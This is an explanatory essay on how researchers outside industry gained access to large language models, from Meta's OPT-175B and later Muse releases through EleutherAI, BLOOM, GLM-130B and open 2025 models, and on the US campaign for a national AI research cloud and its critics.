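The release was mostly well received. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a frequent critic of how companies build language models, told MIT Technology Review, "I applaud the transparency here." The newsletter article *GPT-Free* called the models open source and described access to the code and weights as "nearly unfettered".

The OPT models were not open source by the usual software standard, since an open-source license has to allow any use, including commercial use. Zhang and colleagues defended the restriction on the grounds that researchers should measure the models' limitations before companies built products on them. This argument is reasonable for the largest model but weak for the smallest, which is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a model people had been free to use commercially since 2019. Sameer Singh, who studies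 language models at the University of California, Irvine, supported commercial access to at least the smaller ones, according to UC Irvine's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, an excerpt from an IEEE Spectrum article.

Meta also chose who could study its own model. Meta (2022) gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at a university or industry laboratory, and described their plans in detail. Staff checked each request by hand before sending a download link. These rules probably kept out some people who would have misused the model, but they also gave lower priority to first-year students, independent researchers and journalists. A civil society group might have had neither publications nor a university address. Still, the published criteria covered the applicant's credentials and the detail of the proposal, and did not mention whether the results might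 embarrass Meta, which had just published some unflattering results itself.

Researchers who were granted access still needed hardware to run the model. The IEEE Spectrum article, which BINUS University's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) also excerpts, reported doubts that many researchers would benefit. Maarten Sap likewise remarked that few laboratories had the equipment. The objection was fair in May 2022, and the smaller models only partly answered it because some behavior appears only in larger models. It became less serious within months, for reasons closely related to OPT itself.

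Some of the criticism concerned the model rather than the terms. OPT-175B did not follow instructions well. Given a plain command or question, it tended to write an imaginary dialogue that began with that command, and it easily got stuck repeating itself. The original GPT-3 had similar trouble, but by January 2022 OpenAI had made InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, the default on its API. People therefore could not use OPT-175B to examine what customers were using. The raw model was an advantage for other purposes, since fine-tuning can hide what a model has learned without removing it. Meta later produced versions trained on instructions, called OPT-IML, which the European Open Source AI Index dates to January 2023.

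The design was also two years old. In March 2022, DeepMind had reported that models of this kind were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. It estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, whereas OPT-175B had been trained on 300 billion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that such models may have been undertrained, and suggested that others could continue the training. Google had meanwhile announced PaLM, which had three times as many parameters. A replica of an old model is still good for studying how large language models work, but it is less useful for judging how dangerous the newest ones are.

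Singh thought the logbook and training notes might be more useful to researchers than the model, and hoped such openness would become normal. The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (2022) was more pessimistic, arguing that the models were very expensive and gave their owners an advantage worth protecting.

### Who got the model, and what they used it for

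By 26 July 2022, twelve weeks after the announcement, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests. It had granted access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories. These figures do not give an acceptance rate, because the requests came from individuals as well as institutions, and one university could have sent dozens. Even if most of the universities never managed to run OPT-175B, they could now get the weights of a GPT-3-scale model, which no one had offered academic groups before May.

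Meta's announcement emphasized risk, so its list of what applicants wanted to do with the model is a little surprising. The eleven entries include protein design, quantum physics, mathematical proofs, clinical records, and translation for languages with little written text. Only two relate closely to social harms: moderating online platforms and analyzing bias in survey interviews. Meta chose the examples, perhaps for their variety, and they describe plans rather than finished research. Even so, the powerful free model seems to have attracted many people who wanted to use it for other work, as well as those who wanted to study its faults.

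Some groups did use OPT-175B to examine risks. Stanford's HELM evaluation, for example, covered both OPT-175B and the 66-billion-parameter version, providing an independent check on the kind of measurement Meta had made of its own model. But HELM relied on the models' outputs and tested GPT-3 similarly through an API, so it did not show what access to the weights could add.

Research on compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits, depended on having the weights, because researchers can't compress a model through an API. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used the OPT family to show why the ordinary method stopped working in larger models. From about 6.7 billion parameters upward, a few of the values passing between layers became far larger than the rest, and rounding everything to 8 bits on a common scale made the small values too imprecise. The team kept the few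 large values at 16 bits and rounded the others, which let OPT-175B run in half the memory with no measurable loss of accuracy. Some of the team worked at Meta, so this was only partly outside research.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, went further that October. They worked mainly at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich. Their method works through the model one layer at a time:

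1. It runs a small sample of text through the layer to see which errors would affect the output most.
2. It rounds some of the weights to the few values that 3 or 4 bits allow.
3. It adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded, to make up for the error this has caused.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has rounded the whole layer.

Compressing OPT-175B took about four hours on one A100. On a standard text, the original model had a perplexity of 8.34 (lower is better). Perplexity rose to 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits, whereas simple rounding to 3 bits pushed it above 7,000 and made the model useless. The 3-bit version could run on one 80 GB card, so the release of the weights had helped to weaken one of the main objections to it, that hardly anyone could run the model. A researcher who wanted to know how the original behaved would still have preferred the uncompressed version, since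 small changes in perplexity can hide larger ones in particular behaviors.

The application process for OPT-175B seems to have affected interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) examined how a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. It used OPT-66B because that was the largest openly accessible OPT model and, at the time of the experiments, the largest public model of its type.

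OPT-66B has 4,608 attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when processing each new one. The researchers estimated how much each head mattered to 14 tasks, then removed the least important. Removing about 70 percent of the heads caused little loss of performance. Some of the important ones were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Earlier work had found induction heads in much smaller models. Nobody could have looked for them in GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but researchers could get OPT-66B without applying to Meta. OPT-66B has more than a third of GPT-3's parameters and three times as many as the 20-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had released in February 2022.

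### LLaMA and Meta's later releases

Meta announced a successor, LLaMA, in February 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as more advanced than OPT-175B, and it was also much smaller, with versions from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Following the lesson from DeepMind, Meta trained them on up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported, and could run on one GPU.

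Like OPT's license, Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only noncommercial research, and researchers had to apply for access to every model size. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a file that anyone could download. OpenAI had said it kept GPT-3 behind an API partly because released weights could not be recalled. The leak also let many people study LLaMA without Meta's approval.

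Meta continued to share its models, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a license that allowed most commercial use. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake" in a New York Times article.

By 2026 Meta had become more selective about which models it opened. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 license, a true open-source license. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day warning against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. In October Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) quoted its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that, for security and performance reasons, the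 company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

A few days after Muse Wonder, Meta released a weaker model that anyone could download. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) lists 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) criticizes the model's license, which imposes an acceptable use policy and requires a separate agreement from companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. The license permits internal research, so academics no longer have to apply to Meta for the weights of a very large model, but they cannot get the weights of Meta's best model.

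## Large models built by volunteers, universities and public supercomputers

BigScience was already training its own large model, BLOOM, when Meta announced OPT-175B, and a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing started training GLM-130B three days after the announcement. Both teams finished training in early July 2022. By then companies were no longer the only ones able to train a GPT-3-scale model, although they had provided the computers for GLM-130B and for the best-known smaller models built by outsiders.

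The table compares each model's training compute, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Model | Who led the work | Whose computers | Hardware and time | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtT5-XXL (11 billion parameters, 2020) | Technical University of Munich | Google | Up to 1,024 TPU cores, time not published | At most about 50% |
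| GPT-J (6 billion, 2021) | EleutherAI | Google | 256 TPU cores, about 5 weeks | 5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion, 2022) | EleutherAI | CoreWeave, a cloud company | 96 A100s, 76 days | 18% |
| GLM-130B (130 billion, 2022) | Tsinghua University | Zhipu.AI, a startup | 768 A100s, about 2 months | 99% |
| BLOOM (176 billion, 2022) | BigScience | French government | 384 A100s, about 3.5 months | 123% |

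### EleutherAI and donated computers

EleutherAI formed in July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, to make a public copy of the model. Its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). They worked on Discord, a chat service, where anyone could join and read almost all the discussion.

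EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021, GPT-J that June and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Standard open-source licenses let anyone use the models for any purpose, including commercially. Google gave the group free TPU time through a program for researchers, and CoreWeave provided the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final run took 1,830 hours on twelve eight-GPU servers, and that scaling tests and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours. The final run alone used about 176,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $520,000 at the $2.94 an hour that Lohn and Musser quote for an A100. A university department might conceivably have raised that much, but a volunteer group with no income could not.

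EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3. At the speed Black and colleagues achieved, a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have occupied the same twelve servers for about 14 months. Well into their own training run, they noticed that a coding oversight had given each layer two separate normalization steps instead of the one shared step they had intended. It was too late to start again, so they confirmed on small models that the error made no difference and continued.

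Phang and colleagues write that volunteers sometimes lost interest, delivered work late or didn't deliver it at all. Working in public also let better-funded laboratories take the group's ideas and publish them first, and the group decided to accept this.

### BigScience and the Jean Zay supercomputer

BigScience began with a grant of computing time from GENCI, the French agency that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organized the project with French researchers in natural language processing, and it grew into an international workshop that ran for a year from May 2021. *BLOOM* reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and that hundreds of them contributed directly to the models, data or software.

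BigScience's participants divided into 30 working groups on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. They wrote an ethical charter that emphasized diversity, openness and responsibility, and studied regulations that applied outside the United States. Unlike EleutherAI, BigScience coordinated its work in an invitation-only chat.

Its first well-known model, T0, avoided the cost of training from scratch. The team took an 11-billion-parameter model that Google had released and fine-tuned it on many existing datasets, which volunteers had rewritten as plain-language tasks. T0 outperformed models more than ten times its size on tasks it had not seen. This was a good use of a modest budget, but it depended on a company training and releasing the original model.

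Training BLOOM took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on 48 eight-GPU servers, with four more in reserve. That much computing would cost about $3.2 million at the same cloud price. IDRIS, the center that operates Jean Zay, lists 52 of these servers in the machine, so the project had the entire A100 section for three and a half months.

In earlier tests on older V100s, training of a 104-billion-parameter model had diverged and could not recover. The team suspected the 16-bit number format, which covers a narrow range of values. The final run used A100s, which support another 16-bit format with a much wider range, and had only one loss spike. BigScience also had good reason to be cautious because it had only one chance at a national supercomputer. It kept an extra normalization layer that made training more stable, even though its own experiments had shown that the layer made models worse at tasks given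 without examples.

BigScience published the weights, the code and a detailed record of the training. BLOOM's Responsible AI License, unlike Meta's terms for OPT-175B, let people download the model without applying and use it commercially. The license prohibited some uses, including giving medical advice, predicting whether someone would commit a crime, and publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine had written it. Anyone who shared a modified version had to pass on the same restrictions, but BigScience had no practical way to enforce them.

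Companies also contributed expertise to BLOOM. Its engineering contributors include Deepak Narayanan and Mohammad Shoeybi, who led NVIDIA's paper on splitting large models across GPUs. BigScience trained the model with software from NVIDIA and Microsoft. The French government paid for the computers, but the project still relied on knowledge that companies had built up.

### GLM-130B and Chinese state support

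In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) write that they conceived the model in December 2021 but could find no organization willing to pay for such a large project and let them give the result away. A small donation of GPUs in January let them start testing, and they then ran into hardware failures, software bugs and training runs that diverged. They list more than 30 failed trials at this scale.

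The team tested its code on several kinds of chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910 and other Chinese processors. On 26 April 2022, Zhipu.AI, a startup with close ties to the Tsinghua laboratory, agreed to sponsor the full run. Training began on 6 May on 96 eight-GPU servers and covered 400 billion tokens, about half in English and half in Chinese. The students had access to the cluster for only 60 days, so they had to choose the model's design with less information than they wanted.

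Zeng and colleagues also chose GLM-130B's size so that other researchers could run it. Its uncompressed weights take 260 GB, so they fit on a server with eight of the older 40 GB A100s, while those of OPT-175B and BLOOM do not. They then compressed the model to 4 bits per weight so that it could run on four RTX 3090 gaming cards.

Zeng and colleagues wanted anyone in the world to be able to use the model, but the license for the weights allowed only noncommercial research and prohibited uses that might undermine China's national security or unity. A study of how well the model could write propaganda against the Chinese government would arguably have violated the license.

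Besiroglu and colleagues observe that Chinese research organizations trained a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry. They credit government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which they say offered an unrivaled level of funding and compute. Members of the GLM-130B team had previously built WuDao, BAAI's 1.75-trillion-parameter model of 2021. WuDao was sparse, so its parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute it used. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, worked with Huawei on Pan Gu and with Baidu on Ernie 3.0 Titan, two models that Ganguli and colleagues listed under company names.

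GLM-130B is weaker evidence of state support. One of China's leading universities spent months looking for a sponsor and found a corporate one. Perhaps the state-backed institutes preferred their own projects or were less interested in a model that foreigners could download.

### ProtT5-XXL and the 1 percent comparison

Besiroglu and colleagues call the protein model ProtT5-XXL the largest of its kind from an academically led team, and say it used less than 1 percent of the compute of industry's largest. The model learned from the amino acid sequences of proteins, treating each amino acid as a word. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

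*ProtTrans* (Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of protein models. The team used Summit, Oak Ridge's main supercomputer, for two of them, with 409 and 562 million parameters. The paper's table of settings lists Google's TPUs for ProtT5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, so that model does not seem to have been trained at Oak Ridge. The largest group on the team worked in Munich, and other members worked at Google, NVIDIA and Oak Ridge, among other places. They released the models for others to use.

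The 1 percent figure is also easy to misread. From the number of training steps and the amount of data in each, ProtT5-XXL processed at most about 2.3 trillion amino acids:

6 × (11 × 10^9) × (2.3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is nearly half the compute used for GPT-3, which came out in the same year, and about 6 percent of the compute used for PaLM, Google's 2022 model. Both ratios are well above 1 percent, so the 1 percent figure must be based on a considerably larger model, probably one from 2023. Academics were further behind by then, so the figure doesn't describe the gap in 2020.

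By the end of 2022, ProtT5-XXL was no longer the largest model from an academically led team, unless GLM-130B counts as a company project. Tsinghua researchers led the work on GLM-130B, which used at least twice as much compute as ProtT5-XXL.

### Why few universities could repeat these projects

Each project depended on an arrangement that most universities could not make. EleutherAI borrowed twelve servers from a cloud company, and Tsinghua had a nearby startup that also wanted the model. BigScience got time on a national supercomputer when its newest section was available for one very long job. If ten French universities had each requested that much time on it, the last would have waited about three years.

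Money would not have been enough either, because even teams with expert help needed trial and error. BigScience had experienced engineers from several companies but still had to abandon its approach on the V100s. The Tsinghua students had help from the university's specialists in parallel computing and still needed four months of trials before the final run. A group starting in late 2022 could have avoided some of those failures by reading the notes both teams published, but it would still have needed a cluster for its own trials.

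### How the models compared with those of companies

Black and colleagues compared EleutherAI's models with GPT-3 on the same tests. They gave the models no examples because they could not afford to test GPT-3 with examples through the API.

| Test | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag (most sensible continuation) | 51.8% | 53.5% | 59.2% |
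| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6% | 68.0% | 58.0% |

GPT-NeoX-20B usually scored between GPT-J and GPT-3. It did better than GPT-3 at subtraction, perhaps because its training text contained more mathematics, but GPT-3 was much better at adding three-digit numbers.

Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) included the larger models in a ranking by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model scored higher than another on the same test. An instruction-trained version of GPT-3 won more than 90 percent of its comparisons on accuracy. Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model came second and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model third. OPT-175B was the most accurate model with downloadable weights.

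GLM-130B and BLOOM both ranked in the top ten. BLOOM was near the bottom of that group, next to AI21's Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a commercial model of almost the same size. BigScience had therefore roughly matched one company's best 2021 model, though not the best models of 2022. BLOOM ranked higher for robustness, such as coping with typing errors, than for accuracy.

On most of HELM's 16 main tests, the best downloadable model scored within five points of the best restricted one. The gap was larger on tests of factual knowledge and on finding relevant documents. Liang and colleagues expected PaLM and Gopher, which HELM did not test, to do well, so the true gap was probably larger than the measured one.

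BLOOM's rank is only a rough guide to its ability, partly because HELM tested only English, while BLOOM was trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The two strongest instruction-trained models also had an advantage over the original BLOOM, which had no such training. BigScience later made an instruction-trained version, BLOOMZ. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one question-answering test, a change of format cut BLOOM's score from about 60 percent to 8.5 percent.

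In Zeng and colleagues' own tests, GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by 5 points on LAMBADA and by 0.9 on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. Part of the LAMBADA lead came from the model's ability to read a passage in both directions. A version that read only forward did about as well as GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues also report that BLOOM trailed GLM-130B by 12.7 points on MMLU. They report a BLOOM score of 1 percent on college computer science, where guessing would earn about 25, so at least one of those measurements is probably wrong. An error in one of the 57 subjects would not be enough to explain the gap.

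### What documented training data added

Meta gave researchers the weights of a model somewhat better than BLOOM, but not the text it was trained on. EleutherAI released both its models and the Pile, its training dataset, along with copies of GPT-NeoX-20B saved every 1,000 steps during its 150,000-step training run.

This made new kinds of study possible. Black and colleagues cite research that found GPT-J was more accurate at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in the Pile, which suggests it had partly learned familiar sums and not only a general method. They expected the same of GPT-3, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. Researchers studying memorization used the Pile for similar reasons.

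Other developers built on EleutherAI's work. Zeng and colleagues used the Pile for the English half of GLM-130B's training data, and AI21 confirmed privately to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile. BigScience used EleutherAI's testing software to choose BLOOM's design.

BigScience documented its data even more thoroughly. ROOTS, BLOOM's training collection, has 498 datasets and 1.61 terabytes of text, with a record of where each part came from. The team removed near-duplicates and, in the source it thought riskiest for privacy, deleted personal details such as social security numbers. The documentation also shows how little text the collection has in some languages. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, together account for 0.4 GB, about 0.025 percent of the text, so users could reasonably expect BLOOM to be poor at them.

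Publishing its training data made EleutherAI easier to challenge legally than a company that kept its sources secret. The Pile included a large collection of books from Bibliotik, a site for pirated ebooks, and in 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had that collection taken offline. EleutherAI responded in 2025 with the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text.

### Fully open models in 2025 and 2026

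Publicly funded and nonprofit groups have continued to train models and publish their data, now with far more compute than GPT-3 required. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs of Alps, a public supercomputer. Training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times as much as GPT-3.

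The Swiss team tried to avoid the legal and privacy problems of earlier collections. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including those who opted out after the text was collected. It also used a training method that skips some tokens when calculating the loss, which makes it harder for the model to memorize long passages. The weights are under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use.

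The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters. Its largest version trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute reported that this version performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Alibaba has released Qwen3's weights but not its training data. A separate tool lets users search OLMo's training text for passages that match an OLMo model's output.

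These models are nevertheless further from the frontier in compute than BLOOM was. BLOOM used about 15 percent as much compute as PaLM, the largest company model with published figures in mid-2022. Apertus used a little over 1 percent of the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Better data and training methods have made each FLOP more productive, so the gap in capability may be smaller than the gap in compute.

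Most of these groups still combine public money with company help. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, with NVIDIA contributing slightly more than half.

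## The campaign for a US national research cloud and its critics

American academics began asking for a public computing resource a year before GPT-3 appeared. At first they argued that it would be fairer and save money. By the time Congress acted, competition with China had become a prominent argument for it.

### From a warning to a proposal

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, calculated the cost of developing one of Strubell's language-processing models, which had won an award the year before. Training the finished model once took 120 hours and at most $175 of rented computing. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over about six months, enough to keep about 60 GPUs running constantly, and would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 on Google's cloud.

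Strubell and colleagues thought such costs stifled creativity, because people with good ideas but no large computers had to work on something else. They also thought the costs helped groups with money win more of it and forced poorer groups to rent from companies because they could not afford to buy. They wanted funding agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) to build shared computing centers. The hardware for their own project would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, about half the ordinary rental price. But the cheapest rental, for machines the provider can take back at any moment, cost less than buying, so their case for buying depends a good deal on other projects using the hardware afterward.

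Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington instead urged the companies, in the Las Vegas Sun report of September 2019, to give academics much greater access to their computing. He argued that this was partly in the companies' own interest, since universities train the people they hire.

The political campaign came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy directed. Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource* dates their first call for a "National Research Cloud" to late 2019. They published their case for it in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* on 28 March 2020. Google had spent nearly $1.5 million on computing for a single chatbot, Meena, more than academics could afford. Academics also lacked data, much of which the government held. Li and Etchemendy imagined researchers using Medicare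 and veterans' health records to find ways to improve care, or weather records to forecast crop yields. As a first step, they asked for a task force from government, universities and industry.

The presidents and provosts of 22 universities, including Stanford, signed a letter to the President and Congress supporting the cloud, but accounts of its date conflict. Li and Etchemendy wrote in March 2020 that they were holding it back because of the pandemic. Stanford's later blueprint for the cloud dates the letter's publication to March 2020, while VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported that the universities had sent it in 2019. The organizers' statement at the time is the best evidence, and they probably began collecting signatures in 2019.

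### How the task force became law

On 4 June 2020, a week after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*. Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a companion bill the same day. Under the bill, twelve experts, four each from the federal government, universities and private organizations, would study whether a national resource was advisable and plan one. The bill included no money for the resource itself.

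At the end of June, VentureBeat listed Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI among the plan's supporters. Synced (2020) reported that OpenAI also backed the bill. The Washington Times (2020) added Microsoft to the list and suggested that companies might have to hand over user data. The bill gave little reason to expect this, since it covered only "publicly available" datasets.

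The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also supported the plan. It endorsed the idea in its April 2020 recommendations to Congress. A later statement from Heinrich's office, carried by Capitol Releases, traces the proposal to the commission's final report, but that report came out in March 2021, after the law had passed.

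Congress put the task force into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defense bill. President Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 because he wanted it to repeal a law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post (The Batch, *U.S. New Year's Resolutions for AI*). Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, and the Act became law.

### Which arguments persuaded whom

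National competitiveness was the most visible argument in Congress. Portman said that China was "focused on toppling the United States' leadership in AI", according to MeriTalk SLG. The Act lists continued American leadership as the first purpose of the wider AI initiative. Eshoo put more emphasis on how AI could benefit society. Public statements are only a rough guide to why legislators support a bill, and few of them had to decide on the task force itself, because they were voting on the entire defense budget.

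Supporters also argued that better computing would keep talent in universities. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li wrote that a lack of compute and data sped up the "brain drain" to companies, and proposed spending $1 billion to $10 billion a year on the cloud. The brain drain was real, but its link to compute is less certain, because most academics in CSET's 2022 survey did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry. A national cloud also would not have raised academic salaries.

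The argument for broader participation appealed to both politicians and researchers. Etchemendy told Axios (*Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, 2020) that an academic at a Kansas college, for example, had no means of doing such research. Schmidt and his vice chair, Bob Work, likewise hoped the cloud would open AI research to people outside elite universities and big companies. For researchers, broader participation also meant a wider choice of problems. Stanford's blueprint cites a study that found company research less varied in topic than academic research. It also cites an estimate that 82 percent of the algorithms in use came from nonprofits and universities with government support. That estimate is a good argument for funding basic research, but it doesn't show that the research needed very large computers.

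Independent study of AI's risks barely appeared in the legislation. The June 2020 bill required the task force to consider privacy and civil liberties, but only in connection with the resource and the research done on it. Neither the bill nor Li and Etchemendy's March announcement mentioned testing companies' models or studying the harm those models might do. Researchers developed the argument for such work more fully in 2021, after Congress had ordered the plan.

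### Public science as a counterweight to companies

Bommasani and colleagues argued in their 2021 report on foundation models that companies would make the main decisions about how to use these models, and had commercial reasons to neglect costs to other people, such as lost jobs or environmental damage. Universities, they argued, had a wider range of disciplines and different incentives, and could help set standards for the technology while it was still new, but only if their researchers could work with it.

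They therefore wanted public investment in computing like that behind the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, and called the proposed research cloud a step in this direction. They also considered pooling volunteers' home computers, though slow connections between the machines made this difficult. Even with such efforts, they expected companies' private models to stay well ahead of publicly available ones. Li and Etchemendy were among the report's many authors, so its support for their proposal was not independent.

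In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues added costs to the comparison with physics. They put the cost of training a frontier model at $1 million to $10 million and that of the collider at about $5 billion, enough for 500 to 5,000 training runs. They worked at Anthropic, which developed such models, so they knew the costs well but may also have preferred that governments, not developers, pay for outside research.

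The comparison shows that a rich country could easily afford a public model of GPT-3's size, but it is less useful for estimating the cost of staying at the frontier. Physicists can use a collider for decades and have no commercial rival building a larger one every year. A language model may be out of date within a year or two, and the cost of the largest training runs had been roughly tripling annually. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $10 million to $810 million in four years.

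### Stanford's blueprint

Ho, King and colleagues (2021) turned the proposal into a detailed plan in *Building a National AI Research Resource*. They wrote it after a two-quarter course at Stanford Law School and published it in October 2021, while the government's task force was at work.

Their main computing decision was whether to build or rent. Owning a machine is usually cheaper if it is used almost constantly, and the studies they collected favored owning by a wide margin.

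| Institution | Own machines | Rented from a cloud company | Rental cost relative to owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue University, over five years | – | AWS, Microsoft or Google | 2.7, 3.2 or 5.5 times |
| Indiana University | $10.1 million | $24.9 million for three years | 2.5 times |
| Virginia Tech, over five years | $15.5 million | $136.3 million | 8.8 times |
| Compute Canada, 2016 | – | – | 4 to 10 times |

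Compute Canada, which provided computing to Canadian academics, already ran its own machines, so it had some stake in the result. A large customer could also negotiate discounts on rented computing. But the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. If renting costs four times as much as owning a machine that is always busy, owning is cheaper as long as the machine is busy more than a quarter of the time.

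Etchemendy had told *Science* in January 2021 that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake", because it would be obsolete within a few years. The Purdue and Virginia Tech comparisons partly address this objection, since owning was still cheaper when the cost of the hardware was spread over only five years. Renting had other advantages, since the machines already existed, many researchers knew how to use them, and the companies would keep upgrading them. Ho and colleagues recommended starting with subsidized rental, by expanding an NSF program called CloudBank, while testing a publicly owned machine on a smaller scale.

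Ho and colleagues wanted every academic whose university allowed them to lead research projects to get a basic amount of computing automatically. Students could use it through these academics. People who needed more would apply, and experts would judge the applications. Automatic access would avoid reviewing every small request, which mattered because NSF already needed nearly 240,000 reviews a year for its grants. The proposal left out companies, partly because the country had more than 31 million small businesses and deciding which of them did research would be hard. Nonprofits such as civil society groups and investigative journalists might get access later.

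Access to federal data was harder to arrange than computing power. Agencies kept their data separately under different security rules, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limited how they could share personal records. Ho and colleagues proposed starting with low-risk data such as satellite images. Researchers could apply for access to more sensitive data for each project, and perhaps work on them in secure virtual rooms. Agencies that contributed valuable datasets would get subsidized computing.

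Because these privacy rules restrict sharing records between agencies, Ho and colleagues advised against creating a new federal agency to run the cloud. They preferred to start with federally funded research centers attached to existing agencies, and later move to a partnership governed by officials, academics and people from the technology industry.

For ethics, they recommended requiring an impact statement from anyone who wanted restricted data or extra computing, and investigating users with basic access only after complaints. They worried that having officials review every project in advance would give the government too much influence over what academics studied.

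### The case that the cloud would strengthen big technology companies

On 1 October 2021, AI Now at New York University and Data & Society, two institutes that study the social effects of technology, told the task force that it should reconsider the idea of a national research cloud. They argued that the government could not realistically build enough computing power in the short or medium term without the large technology companies, so a program meant to make AI more democratic would pay the companies that already dominated it (AI Now Institute, 2021).

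The companies also supplied the software and working environments that shaped how people did AI research. Students who learned on those systems would probably keep using them. If universities and the government came to depend on a few cloud companies, those companies would become harder to regulate. According to the response, this would undercut President Biden's policy, announced that July, of challenging dominant technology platforms.

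The critics had some evidence about the motives of the plan's supporters. NSCAI, whose members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, had recommended partnerships with companies as a way of "avoiding high start-up costs of a government-run data center". An AWS executive had praised the plan while advertising the benefits of AWS. Stanford's blueprint disclosed that the university had lobbied for the task force, and that HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. Li had joined the task force. Ho and colleagues wrote that no donor had taken part in their work, and they recommended testing a publicly owned machine, which a cloud company would be unlikely to want.

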